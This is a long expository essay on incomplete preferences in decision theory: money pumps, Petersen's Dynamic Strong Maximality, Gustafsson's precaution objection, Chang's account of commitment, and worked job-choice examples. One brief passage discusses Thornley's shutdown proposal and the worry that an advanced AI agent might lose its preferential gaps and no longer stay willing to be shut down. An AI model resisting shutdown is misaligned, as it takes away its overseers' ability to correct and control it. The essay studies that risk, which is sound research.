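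What the rule permits depends on when the agent does this calculation. In the invented pizza example, chance decides the starting pizza. If John and David wait until they see which pizza they have, the rule lets them refuse every trade, because each possible trade suits one of them and not the other. But both did worse by always refusing than under a partial contract. If they instead apply the rule to complete policies before they know their starting pizza, it forbids always refusing and, given their utilities, permits only policies in which they always accept at least one of the two kinds of trade.

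The Caprice Rule can capture the gains from the contract under uncertainty, but only by making the pair act much as they would have under the contract. If they always trade mushroom for anchovy, they appear to prefer anchovy, at least within this set of offers. Wentworth had objected that small examples leave out most possible trades, and he suspected that the Caprice Rule relies on this.

### Petersen's theorems

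Petersen calls an agent with gaps "invulnerable" if it is never forced into a sure loss, and never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to do otherwise.

He requires the agent's preferences to satisfy Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than full transitivity and named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If the agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, it must not strictly prefer the last option to the first. This rules out the cycles that make classic money pumps work. An agent's preferences have a transitive completion exactly when they meet this condition, so it covers every agent whose gaps could in principle be filled without contradiction.

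The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a rule called Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than some other option, then eliminates any option that it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose it prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, but has a gap between A and C. The usual rule for agents with gaps eliminates only B. Strong Maximality also eliminates C, because the agent finds C exactly as good as B. Bradley proves that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

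Petersen extends this to sequences of choices with Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available;
- no other acceptable plan was better than it at an earlier point.

In the souring pump, an agent that has traded A for B can then keep B or take A-. Both options pass the first condition, because the agent has a preferential gap between them. But at the start, ending up with A- was worse than keeping A, so taking A- fails the second condition. In the sweetening pump, keeping A fails the first condition immediately, because the plan that leads to A+ is better.

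Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat its own future choices, so Petersen considers several kinds of agent separately.

| Agent | How it chooses | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Applies Strong Maximality to one offer at a time | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss, though it may take one by chance | Suzumura consistency, no uncertainty |
| Naive | Uses DSM to pick a plan, and picks again at every step | Invulnerable | Suzumura consistency; with uncertainty, also stable preferences, plans that cover every contingency, and probabilities that don't depend on later plans |
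| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and works backwards with DSM | Invulnerable | Suzumura consistency; with uncertainty, probabilities may depend on later plans |
| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and sticks to it | Invulnerable | It must keep to the plan even against its current preferences |

The naive agent avoids loss because its judgments of plans are consistent over time. Petersen shows that any plan it finds acceptable now will stay acceptable, and that any plan it accepts later is one it would have accepted earlier. It can therefore reconsider at every step without ending up with a loss.

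The condition on probabilities excludes cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted what the agent will do and arranged the rewards accordingly. In that problem, the chance that the agent finds a full box depends on what it plans to do if it sees one. Petersen's result for sophisticated agents covers these cases too.

Sophisticated agents plan by backward induction, which gives no prediction when the agent could choose either of two options later. Petersen borrows a method from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz to solve this. The agent splits the problem into versions, one for each choice it might make, solves each version and picks the best solution. With Strong Maximality alone, this doesn't always prevent losses, because two options can both be acceptable on a short menu even if a longer menu would rule one of them out. For example, B and A- are both acceptable until A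 is added, which rules out A-. DSM fixes this by keeping track of the earlier comparisons.

Petersen gives no formal derivation for resolute agents, since an agent that carries out an initially undominated plan obviously avoids a dominated result. Together, the theorems show that an agent can have incomplete preferences without losing anything by its own standards. They do not settle whether DSM gradually makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete, a point on which Petersen and Wentworth disagree.

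### Gustafsson's objection

The Caprice Rule and DSM both protect the agent in the souring pump by making its second choice depend on A, which it has already given up. Gustafsson objects that a rational agent should ignore A once it is gone and choose only according to its preferences among the options it still has. He calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability.

If he is right, an agent with a gap between B and A- does nothing irrational by taking A-. Yet an agent that makes both trades ends up with A- when it could have kept A, which it prefers, so it must have made a mistake. Gustafsson concludes that the mistake was the first trade, because the agent can look back and regret turning down A but has no reason to regret turning down B, which it doesn't prefer to A-. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first trade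 is irrational even if the agent would have stopped at B.

From this he derives a precautionary principle. An agent should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything better. An agent that follows it escapes the souring pump by refusing the first trade. But Gustafsson then constructs a longer sequence, the Precaution Money Pump, in which following the principle forces the agent to take a loss.

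Suppose the agent has the accounting job. It receives up to four offers, and the sequence ends as soon as it accepts one. Gustafsson works backwards:

- **Fourth offer: skydiving with a dollar less pay.** The agent has a gap between this and accounting, so it might accept or refuse.
- **Third offer: skydiving at full pay.** If the agent refuses, it might end up skydiving for a dollar less, and it can't get anything it prefers to skydiving at full pay. As a precaution, it accepts.
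- **Second offer: accounting with two dollars less pay.** If the agent refuses, it will end up skydiving. It has a gap between these two results, so it might accept or refuse.
- **First offer: accounting with a dollar less pay.** If the agent refuses, it might lose two dollars instead, and it can't get anything it prefers to accounting with one dollar less. As a precaution, it accepts.

The agent therefore gives up a dollar of pay to keep a job it already had. Gustafsson holds that rational preferences can't force an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, even one as unlikely as this sequence, so he concludes that rationality requires complete preferences.

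The Caprice Rule instead eliminates all three results with a pay cut, because the agent could have the same job at full pay. The agent can then either refuse every offer or accept only the third, and neither option involves a loss. The dispute is therefore about whether the agent may let its later choices depend on what it turned down.

Even by Gustafsson's standards, an agent in the souring pump may keep B at the second offer, although Separability implies that it may also take A-. But he says that an agent deciding on the first trade may not rely on its knowledge that it will keep B. His argument for precaution makes no assumptions about the agent's beliefs, so he applies it even when the agent is certain.

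This is the least convincing part of Gustafsson's argument. It is hard to see why anyone should pay to avoid a mistake that they are certain they won't make and can easily avoid. Gustafsson acknowledges that the result may seem puzzling, and traces the puzzle to a related objection, that an agent certain to follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. He agrees that this would block his argument, but it contradicts separability, which he defends with a separate argument against resolute choice.

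However, the gap rules require less than resolute choice can. To avoid the classic money pump, a resolute agent with cyclic preferences has to refuse a trade that it strictly prefers at the time. As Petersen stresses, DSM never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, because the agent uses the past only to decide between options that it doesn't rank. Someone could therefore reject resolute choice in the classic pump and still accept DSM. But an agent that follows DSM still treats identical menus differently depending on how it reached them, which violates separability.

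Thornley also replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while he himself is asking how advanced artificial agents will behave. An agent with gaps has a good reason to follow a rule that prevents losses and never goes against its preferences, even if the rule violates a philosopher's principle. In a later paper, *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) concede that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

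An agent can also avoid sure losses without remembering what it gave up. The economist Michael Mandler showed that an agent with gaps is protected if it keeps what it has unless offered something it strictly prefers. If its strict preferences are transitive, every trade improves on everything it held before, so it can't be led from A to A-. It would also refuse all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump. This is essentially how Wentworth's pizza committee behaves, and it has the same drawback of missing A+ in the sweetening pump. To get every sure gain as well, an agent has to look ahead.

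### Whether AI systems would keep their gaps

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the argument that advanced AI systems must behave like expected utility maximisers, but he thinks it fails most clearly for the continuity axiom, and his objection doesn't rest on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires, among other things, that it prefer a gamble between A and C to B if the chance of C is small enough. An agent that refuses any risk of C violates this. It would pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk was 10%, 0.01% or even smaller. That may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, because the agent might have ended up with C if it hadn't paid.

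Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds. He says he only wants to model how AI systems behave, whereas Thornley asks whether they will really decide by maximising expected utility. Bales therefore treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which could matter if an agent's rule for avoiding losses also makes its choices fit a complete ranking. He discusses this in a footnote and admits that he can't do justice to the issue there, so it is an opinion more than a rebuttal of Thornley.

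Even if Thornley is right that agents can keep their gaps at no loss, it doesn't follow that they will try to. Agents usually have a reason to protect their strict preferences. If an agent prefers X to Y and someone reverses that preference, it will later choose Y, which it now considers worse. But if the agent has no preference between X and Y and comes to prefer X, it will later choose X, which it doesn't object to now. Thornley calls this a serious limitation for his shutdown proposal, since an agent that doesn't mind losing its gaps might not stay willing to be shut down.

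Thornley mentions two possible solutions. The first is Timothy L. Williamson's argument that agents will often want to keep their gaps, because filling them would change how they choose between other options in ways that look bad to them now. Thornley was not convinced by the short version of that argument. The second is to train an agent to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake, but he says he wouldn't want to rely on this.

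### Gaps between gambles

Some gaps may have to close even if an agent can keep the ones it started with. Suppose it has a gap between A and B that persists when either is slightly improved. It must choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Sweetened gamble | B+ | A+ |

Philosophers call this "opaque sweetening", because the agent knows it can get a sweetened prize but doesn't know which one. The agent doesn't rank A against B+ or B against A+, so it has no preference between the two results however the coin lands, and it might seem free to choose either gamble. But the sweetened gamble offers better versions of the same prizes with the same chances.

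Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble. They rely on stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. The opposing principle, statewise maximality, permits you not to prefer a gamble if you are certain you won't prefer its result.

One argument for statewise maximality is that you would have no preference between the results if you knew how the coin had landed, so you should have none now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that you can't always adopt the attitudes of your better-informed self. Suppose one gamble gives you A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives you the reverse. You will certainly prefer one to the other once you know how the coin landed, but before the toss you should be indifferent.

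Another argument is that gambles matter only for their final outcomes, so a gamble can't be preferable if none of its possible outcomes is. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a choice between a career in law, which pays better, and one in poetry, which is more fulfilling. If the sweetening is an extra dollar of pay, the sweetened gamble offers better pay than the plain one and the same overall prospect of fulfilment. So everything the agent cares about in the outcomes either favours the sweetened gamble or is neutral.

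The same conclusion follows from the model with several utility functions. In the career example, let B+ be a slightly better skydiving job that scores 5 on security and 10 on adventure. The plain gamble averages 7 on security and 6 on adventure, and the sweetened gamble averages 8 and 7. The sweetened gamble scores higher on both functions, although the functions disagree about which gamble gives the better result whichever way the coin lands. The agent therefore prefers the sweetened gamble but still has no preference between accounting and skydiving.

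Francis and Gustafsson also offer a more formal argument. They assume that preferences are transitive, and that when comparing two gambles you can ignore any state in which both give the same result (the "sure-thing principle"). Their other main assumption concerns options that are easy to compare. If one outcome is at least as good as another in every way you care about, as an apple is compared with poison, then you don't care which side of a fair coin gives you which. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

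| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble is the one above it with the poison and a piece of fruit swapped, and the remaining state left alone. You should be indifferent to each swap, so you should be indifferent between the first gamble and the last. These two differ only in that the apple and the orange have changed places. So you should not care which side of a coin gives you an apple and which an orange, even if you have a gap between apples and oranges.

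The same reasoning applies to A and B. The agent should be indifferent between the plain gamble and its mirror image, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than that mirror image however the coin lands, so by transitivity the agent should prefer it to the plain gamble too.

Francis and Gustafsson hold that this argument leaves the gap between apples and oranges open. A critic might object that if we can say how much better each is than poison, perhaps we can compare the two amounts. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the amounts need not lie on a single scale, so knowing how much better each fruit is than poison doesn't tell us how apples compare with oranges.

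## The case that choosing creates preferences

Wentworth and Thornley disagree about whether an agent has a reason to fill its gaps. But choosing may fill them even if the agent doesn't intend it to. Suppose the job-seeker, who prefers neither accounting nor skydiving, takes the skydiving job. A year later, she would turn down the accounting firm even if it offered her more money. She may have discovered that she liked skydiving better all along, or she may have acquired a new preference.

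Ruth Chang has the fullest account of how choosing could create preferences. Her account is about reasons, so it applies to preferences only if rational agents prefer what they have most reason to choose. It also relies mainly on commitment, which may or may not accompany a choice.

### How a commitment creates a reason

Chang's account starts from options that are on a par. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) sorts comparisons by whether two options differ in value and whether that difference favours one of them.

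| Relation | Favours one option? | Greater than zero? | Rational response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | yes | yes | choose the better one |
| Equally good | no | no | pick either |
| On a par | no | yes | commit to one, or drift into one |

Options can be on a par when they are about equally good overall but good in very different ways. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, for example, may both be delicious, though the sorbet is tart and cool and the pie is sweet and warm. The difference between them favours neither, but it isn't zero, whereas the difference between two identical bowls of sorbet would be.

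Most reasons, such as a job's pay, don't depend on anyone's will. Chang calls these "given" reasons. She thinks that when given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can create a further reason by putting her will behind some feature of one option. If the job-seeker commits to the adventure of skydiving, she gains a new reason to choose it, and she may then have most reason to become a skydiver.

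Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, compares this to inventing a word. A teacher who wants a term for "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" can stipulate that "glig" means that, and then it does for her. Similarly, if you are casually dating Harry and he is in hospital, his full bedpan seems to be the nurses' problem, but once you commit to him, it seems to give you a reason to empty it yourself.

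Her argument that the will can really do this has three steps:

- A commitment isn't a belief, desire, emotion or intention. Other people could share your evidence that Harry is wonderful without being committed to him, for example. It is an act of willing something to be a reason.
- Willing something to be a reason presupposes that you can make it one.
- No plausible independent principle would give you a reason that you can't create as a reward for acting as if you could create it. So if commitments do give us new reasons, the reasons must come from the willing itself.

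A sceptic can accept all this and still hold that commitments only make us feel that we have new reasons. Chang thinks this power to create reasons needs explaining. She argues in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that social practices, human interests and values cannot adequately explain it. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021), she appeals instead to metaphysical grounding, the idea that one fact can hold in virtue of another.

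Commitments can't change what a person should do when her given reasons already favour one option. Chang imagines an oncologist close to developing a cancer vaccine, whose work would suffer if she had surgery to give Harry a kidney. Committing to Harry gives her a reason to donate, but she still has more reason not to. Like a completion, a commitment can therefore add a preference where there was a gap, but it can't overturn a preference that rests on given reasons.

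### Creating a preference or discovering one

If the job-seeker discovered that she preferred skydiving, there was already an answer before she chose, and she could have got it wrong. On Chang's account there was no such answer. Someone else with the same given reasons could have committed to security and become an accountant, and neither would have made a mistake.

Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, points out that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street, while others have most reason to teach or scuba dive. She doubts that passive facts about their psychology explain this. But people also differ in talent, taste and upbringing, and someone who thinks we discover our preferences rather than create them can say that these differences are enough to explain it.

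Her dessert example is more persuasive. Someone tastes the sorbet and the pie and judges that neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie but doesn't change her judgment. What matters is how they taste to her now, and she is the authority on that, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. The same may hold for a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, if what matters is which seems worse to her.

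Even if there was nothing to discover at first, the job-seeker's later preference might not come from an act of will. She gains skills and friends during a year of skydiving, and these are new given reasons to stay. Chang calls these "downstream effects" and distinguishes them from the reason the commitment itself creates. A preference that appears only after a year is therefore weak evidence for Chang's account. A better test would be whether the preference appears as soon as the person commits, before the choice has any consequences. Psychologists have looked for changes in how people rate options just after choosing, though such a change need not come from an act of will.

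### Raz on wanting and Bratman on planning

Joseph Raz also gives the will a role when reasons don't rank the options. He thinks reasons make several options eligible, and a person can then choose the one she wants. *Hard Choices* discusses his example of a diner choosing between a pear and a banana that can't be compared. Raz says that wanting the pear can make choosing it rational, even though the want isn't one of the considerations used to compare the two. This explains the choice without implying that it creates a lasting preference, since the diner may want the banana tomorrow.

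Chang objects that if the diner's want is relevant to which fruit to choose, it should have counted from the start, and the pear would then have been better. If it isn't relevant, using it to decide replaces the original choice with a different one.

One could make a similar complaint about Chang's own account. Adventure already counted in favour of skydiving before the job-seeker committed to it, and it counts again afterwards. She answers that the same fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, one given and one created by the will. But Raz could also say that a want plays a second role once the comparison is over, so the objection doesn't clearly favour her account over his. The clearer difference is that a commitment can continue to guide later choices.

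Michael Bratman uses plans to explain this continuity. A plan settles a question so that a person can stop deliberating and organise other things around the answer. A policy does the same for recurring situations, as when someone always turns down a second drink before driving. Bratman also describes "self-governing policies", which are intentions to treat certain desires as reasons when deliberating. If the job-seeker's values leave open how much adventure should count, she can adopt a policy of giving it a lot of weight, and she will then consistently choose adventurous jobs.

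Bratman denies that intending to do something gives you a reason to do it. If it did, you could give yourself a reason to cut off your thumb just by intending to. Chang agrees, but she thinks commitments do create reasons, so she concludes that they can't be plans or policies. She argues that a self-governing policy doesn't create reasons either, because a policy of treating something as a reason involves pretence if it isn't one, and didn't make it a reason if it already was.

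However, this dilemma has less force when reasons leave open how much weight a consideration should get. Adventure is already a reason to become a skydiver, so a policy of giving it more weight could settle the choice without creating a reason or pretending that one exists. On Bratman's account, the job-seeker could come to choose skydiving reliably without coming to prefer it in any deeper sense. Her choices might even be more stable than a commitment would make them, because rational planners don't usually reopen settled questions without new information.

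### Acting with the gap still open

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict between their values, and that acting does not resolve it. In his 1986 book, also called *Hard Choices*, an option is admissible if it is best under at least one way of weighing the values that the agent still takes seriously. The agent can take any admissible option, or use a secondary test such as avoiding the worst possible result. Levi thought that settling the conflict takes further inquiry.

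In the career example, accounting scores 10 on security and 3 on adventure, and skydiving scores 4 and 9. Each is best on one of the two functions, so both are admissible. Suppose a third option, an office job at a skydiving school, scores 6 and 5. It beats accounting only if security gets less than a third of the weight, and it beats skydiving only if security gets more than two-thirds. No weighting makes it the best of the three, so Levi's test rules it out. The Caprice Rule would allow it, because neither of the other jobs scores higher on both functions. Levi's test is therefore stricter, but it doesn't require the agent to rank accounting against skydiving.

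In a 1977 essay, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described an even simpler way to act without a ranking, which they called picking. They distinguished it from choosing, which one does for a reason that favours the option. A shopper who wants one tin of soup from a shelf of identical tins just takes one. She doesn't prefer it to the others, and taking it gives her no reason to look for the same tin next time. An agent with a gap could pick in the same way, but while a small discount on one tin would decide the matter for the shopper, a similar improvement to one of the agent's options might not.

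Chang thinks that picking arbitrarily is appropriate between equally good options, but not in hard choices. She says it would be irrational to choose between two careers by flipping a coin. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she adds that arbitrarily declaring one option better doesn't settle how they compare. A teacher can announce that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's, but that doesn't make it true, even when little depends on the answer.

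Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser could accept the point about the paintings, since picking doesn't express a judgement that one option is better. Chang also allows something close to picking. In *Hard Choices*, a person can "drift" into a career because it is the easiest path or will please her parents, without putting her will behind those features. This is a rational response to options on a par. Drifting creates no new reason, so Chang agrees that someone can choose between two options and leave the gap open. She disagrees with Levi about whether the will can close the gap without further inquiry.

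### Taking back a commitment

According to Chang, you can end a commitment at will, "even in the next moment". But if you have committed to Harry and he has come to rely on you, you may still owe him something after you stop willing his interests to be reasons. Commitments to someone you have never met, such as a celebrity, are much easier to abandon.

If a person can end her commitment to skydiving at any time, the commitment fills the gap only while she maintains it. The given reasons for accounting and skydiving remain on a par throughout. Her preference for skydiving can be real while it lasts, but the commitment does not guarantee that she will still prefer skydiving tomorrow.

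In Chang's example of the single-souring pump, someone gives up investment banking for interior design, then gives up design for a banking job identical to the first except that it has no year-end bonus. She ends up with a worse job than one she could have had. Unlike in her earlier tea and coffee example, Chang now holds that such a sequence can be rational, because people need to be free to change direction even if it leaves them worse off. So Chang's kind of commitment, unlike Thornley's and Petersen's rules, does not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated results.

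*Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Schaab 2019) raises a deeper problem. A reason can guide you only if you can fail to act on it. Suppose you commit to philosophy and then go to law school instead. If your reason to do philosophy depended entirely on your will, it disappeared when your will changed, so you haven't gone against any reason. Harry's expectations could explain what you did wrong in abandoning him, but those are given reasons, and a private commitment may create no expectations.

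Schaab's solution is that a commitment makes us accountable to ourselves, so breaking it violates an obligation. Chang could instead say that a person can still have a commitment that she fails to act on. Chang describes an unhappy wife who despises her husband and tends to ignore his interests, but is still committed to him. If that is possible, the will that creates a reason is distinct from the intention that leads to action, and the two can conflict. But then other people would struggle to tell whether the wife has broken her commitment or given it up. Chang's own test of whether you are committed to someone is how that person's needs strike you, which only you can observe directly.

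A commitment can also last without constant effort. *Making Up One's Self* describes how someone can endorse an earlier assessment when the time comes to act, without repeating the whole deliberation. This would explain why people often behave consistently even though they remain free to reconsider their commitments.

### One gap or many

A commitment can be specific or general. You might will only that Harry's need for a kidney be a reason to give him yours, or you might will that his interests in general be reasons for you. How many preferential gaps a commitment fills therefore depends on its content.

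A general commitment to adventure could affect the job-seeker's choice of holidays and hobbies as well as her career. In the model with several utility functions, we can represent a very strong commitment to adventure by dropping the security function, so that the agent ranks everything by adventure. She then prefers skydiving to accounting unless the accounting firm offers a raise of at least $60,000, the amount that makes accounting score as high on adventure as skydiving. Apart from ties, dropping a function never reverses a preference that both functions supported, which matches Chang's limit on what commitments can do.

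Chang doesn't say that every commitment is this strong. A weaker one might make the job-seeker prefer skydiving to accounting at its original salary, but leave a gap if the firm offered $20,000 more.

Specific commitments can also conflict, since any new preference might complete a cycle. An agent that fills gaps one at a time therefore has to check each new commitment against the others, or at least drop one when a conflict appears. A general commitment that works like a single utility function avoids these conflicts, but it also settles choices the agent may not have thought about.

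### The football fan

The essay that introduced Atticus also uses John Wentworth as an example. If he had grown up in Manchester, he would support Manchester United, and if he had grown up in Liverpool, he would support Liverpool. In either case, he would refuse to switch. Suppose he grew up in Manchester. We can say that this gave him a preference for United, or that he has a lasting gap between the two clubs and by default sticks with the one he already supports. Both descriptions fit the story so far.

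To separate them, we could offer him season tickets. Assume that any preference he has formed for United is strong enough to outweigh £1.

| Situation | If he has formed a preference for United | If he has a gap and keeps what he has |
|---|---|---|
| Has United, can swap for Liverpool | refuses | refuses |
| Has United, can swap for Liverpool plus £1 | refuses | refuses |
| Has Liverpool because of a mix-up, can swap for United | accepts | refuses |
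| Has neither, can take either | takes United | may take either |
| Has neither, can take United, or Liverpool plus £1 | takes United | may take either |

Sweetening the swap doesn't show whether he has a preference or only a default, because he refuses in both cases. Tests that change his starting point are more useful. After a mix-up, he will try to get back to United if he prefers it, but if it was only his default, the mix-up gives him a new one.

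The results are harder to interpret if his default is to stick with the first club he supported. He would then choose United in every row, just as if he preferred it. We could offer him £1 to give up this rule and toss a coin whenever he has to choose between the clubs. If he prefers United, he should refuse, since £1 isn't enough to make up for often getting Liverpool. If he has a gap, he may accept. Acceptance would therefore suggest that he was only following a rule, while a refusal would be consistent with either explanation.

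The same tests apply to the job-seeker who became a skydiver. She may keep refusing accounting jobs just to stay where she is, so her refusals don't show that she has formed a preference. We would have better evidence if she lost her job, received both offers again and still chose skydiving for slightly less pay. Even then, we would need to rule out that her new friends and skills explain the preference before attributing it to an act of will.

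### Reasons to leave a gap open

An agent may not need to fill a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is choosing one of five objects and knows she prefers A to the rest. She does not need to rank the other four.

When a gap does affect the choice, it may be better to wait. In 1979 the economist David Kreps analyzed how people rank menus they will choose from later. Someone booking a restaurant for tomorrow may prefer one that serves both steak and chicken to one that serves only one of them, because she doesn't know what she will feel like eating. Kreps showed that, under certain conditions, a person who values flexibility in this way behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and expected to choose the best item once she knew them.

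Suppose the job-seeker thinks it equally likely that in a year she will care only about security or only about adventure. If she can keep both offers open, she expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. Taking either job now gives her an average of 6.5, so she should be willing to give up as much as 3 points to wait. She would lose that advantage if a commitment made today led her to turn down one of the offers.

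This calculation assumes that she can assign probabilities to her future tastes and compare points on the two functions, and an agent with a gap may be unable to do either. Waiting can still be clearly better if it loses her no points. Waiting then gives her 10 if security turns out to matter and 9 if adventure does, while accounting gives her 10 or 3 and skydiving gives her 4 or 9. But if waiting loses her a point either way, it gives her 9 or 8, which is worse than accounting if security matters and better if adventure does. She may then also have a gap between waiting and accounting.

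The case for waiting also depends on whether she will learn anything. If the gap comes from ignorance, a month's work experience in each job might close it, but if Chang is right that the careers are on a par, more facts may not help. She could still wait in case her tastes change, but each month costs her salary and an employer may withdraw its offer. If the skydiving company withdraws first, she may become an accountant without ever having preferred accounting.

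## Whether remembering past choices fills gaps one by one

An agent can also come to choose consistently without any act of will, by keeping a record of its past choices. The rules that protect an agent in the souring pump depend on such a record. But each choice the agent remembers restricts what it may choose later. If these restrictions accumulate, an agent that began with many gaps could end up with no free choices left.

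### The charge of lazy completion

A commenter on *Why not subagents* argued that an agent following Thornley's Caprice Rule, which lets it take any available course that isn't worse than another, still completes its preferences, only lazily. According to the commenter, whenever the agent's preferences leave a decision open, the agent adds a preference for whatever it picks, along with any preferences that follow from the new one. A program fills in a lazy data structure by working out each entry only when it needs that entry. Once it has needed every entry, the structure is as full as if the program had worked them all out at the start.

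The commenter also concluded that an agent expecting to complete its preferences over time should be indifferent to a contract that completes them now.

Thornley agrees that the agent may not mind losing its gaps, but he doesn't think this has anything to do with its expectations. He says the commenter's main charge is right, but adds that the agent's preferences become complete only once it has had the chance to choose from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

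The policy in *There are no coherence theorems* forbids the agent to choose anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. A reader suspected that someone who saw only the agent's decisions would never see it violate completeness. Thornley gave a more exact answer about this policy, saying that the agent becomes "functionally complete" when, for every pair of options with a gap, it has turned down something it strictly prefers to one of the two.

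Until then, an observer who knows that the agent prefers A plus a dollar to A can detect the gap. Suppose the agent picks A over B, then swaps A for B, then refuses to swap B for A plus a dollar. The first two choices suggest that it has no strict preference between A and B, and the refusal rules out indifference. The policy allows all three choices because the agent never takes anything worse than what it has turned down.

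Thornley concedes that memory can make an agent look complete, but disputes how soon this happens. How far the charge succeeds depends on what the agent stores, how long it keeps that information, and whether it dislikes the options it refuses or merely avoids them.

### Six jobs and three kinds of memory

An invented example shows how much depends on what the agent stores. Suppose there are three accounting jobs, a1, a2 and a3, each better paid than the one before, and three skydiving jobs, b1, b2 and b3, that improve in the same way. On the two utility functions from the career example, they score as follows:

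| | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Adventure | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Every accounting job scores higher on security and lower on adventure than every skydiving job, so all nine accounting-skydiving pairs are gaps.

Three job-seekers, Rosa, Ben and Flo, start with these preferences and make the same two choices. Each is first offered a2 or b1 and takes b1. Later that job ends, and each is offered a3 or b3 and takes a3. They differ only in what they remember.

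- Rosa records each choice as a preference and works out what follows from it.
- Ben records only the jobs he has turned down, and bars any job that is worse than one of them.
- Flo records nothing.

The table shows which job Rosa and Ben would have to take from each pair after each choice. "Open" means either job is allowed. Every pair stays open for Flo.

| Pair | Rosa, after one choice | Rosa, after two | Ben, after one choice | Ben, after two |
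|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 or b1 | b1 | b1 | b1 | both barred |
| a1 or b2 | b2 | b2 | b2 | both barred |
| a1 or b3 | b3 | b3 | b3 | b3 |
| a2 or b1 | b1 | b1 | open | a2 |
| a2 or b2 | b2 | b2 | open | a2 |
| a2 or b3 | b3 | b3 | open | open |
| a3 or b1 | open | a3 | open | a3 |
| a3 or b2 | open | a3 | open | a3 |
| a3 or b3 | open | a3 | open | open |

Rosa does what the commenter described. There are 20 ways to merge the two lists of jobs into one ranking without ties. Once she records that she prefers b1 to a2, she must also prefer every skydiving job to a1 and a2. That settles six pairs and leaves four possible rankings, which differ only in the position of a3. Her second choice puts a3 at the top and settles the other three pairs. Her full ranking is now a3, b3, b2, b1, a2, a1.

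How quickly Rosa fills her gaps depends on which pairs she is offered. Taking a1 over b3 first would have settled all nine pairs, while taking a3 over b1 first would have settled only that pair. Each open choice settles at least the pair offered, so she can face at most nine such choices.

Rosa also has to work out the implied preferences. If she recorded only her choices, she could later take a1 over b3. She would then prefer b3 to b1, b1 to a2, a2 to a1 and a1 to b3, which is a cycle.

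Ben's record works differently. He turned down a2 in his first choice, so he now bars a1, and this settles the three pairs that contain a1. It doesn't settle the pair he chose from, a2 and b1, so he can take either if someone offers them again.

Ben's second choice settles that pair, but in the opposite direction from his first. Because he turned down b3, he can no longer choose b1 or b2. If he is offered a2 and b1 again, he must take a2, although he took b1 the first time, whereas Rosa would take b1. The commenter's description doesn't fit Ben, because he hasn't added a preference for what he picked.

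Ben's gaps also don't fill steadily. After his first choice, he had to take b1 over a1, but after his second he has barred both, so his past choices no longer determine which to take. His second choice leaves five pairs settled, two with both jobs barred, and two open.

One of the open pairs, a3 and b3, can never close while these six jobs are the only ones. Ben bars a job only if it is worse than something he has turned down, and no job on the list is better than a3 or b3. If he later takes b3 over a3, he bars only one more job, a2, and can still take either top job next time. To close the pair, he would have to refuse a new, better job. For example, if he took b3 over a4, a new accounting job better than a3, he would bar a3 and would then have to take b3 over a3.

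This shows how Thornley's condition might never hold. The condition requires the agent to turn down a better option, which it can never do if it has a gap between two options and prefers no other option to either. Petersen's bound on how far memory can complete an agent's preferences relies on the same fact.

Flo keeps all nine gaps, but the single-souring pump can succeed against her. Suppose that after she takes b1 over a2, someone offers to swap b1 for a1. Flo has no preference between b1 and a1, and she has forgotten a2, so she may accept. If she tosses a coin to decide, she has a one in two chance of ending up with a1 when she could have had a2. Gustafsson would find nothing wrong with her second choice on its own.

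Rosa refuses a1 because she has recorded a preference for b1 over it, and Ben refuses it because it is worse than the a2 he gave up. Ben's smaller record protects him from this money pump as well as Rosa's full set of preferences protects her. An agent therefore needs some memory to trade freely between unranked options without loss, but it doesn't need to store its choices as preferences.

### How long the memory lasts

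Ben follows the literal wording of Thornley's earlier policy, which applies to any option the agent has "previously" turned down. The policy sets no time limit, so on a plain reading it covers the agent's whole life.

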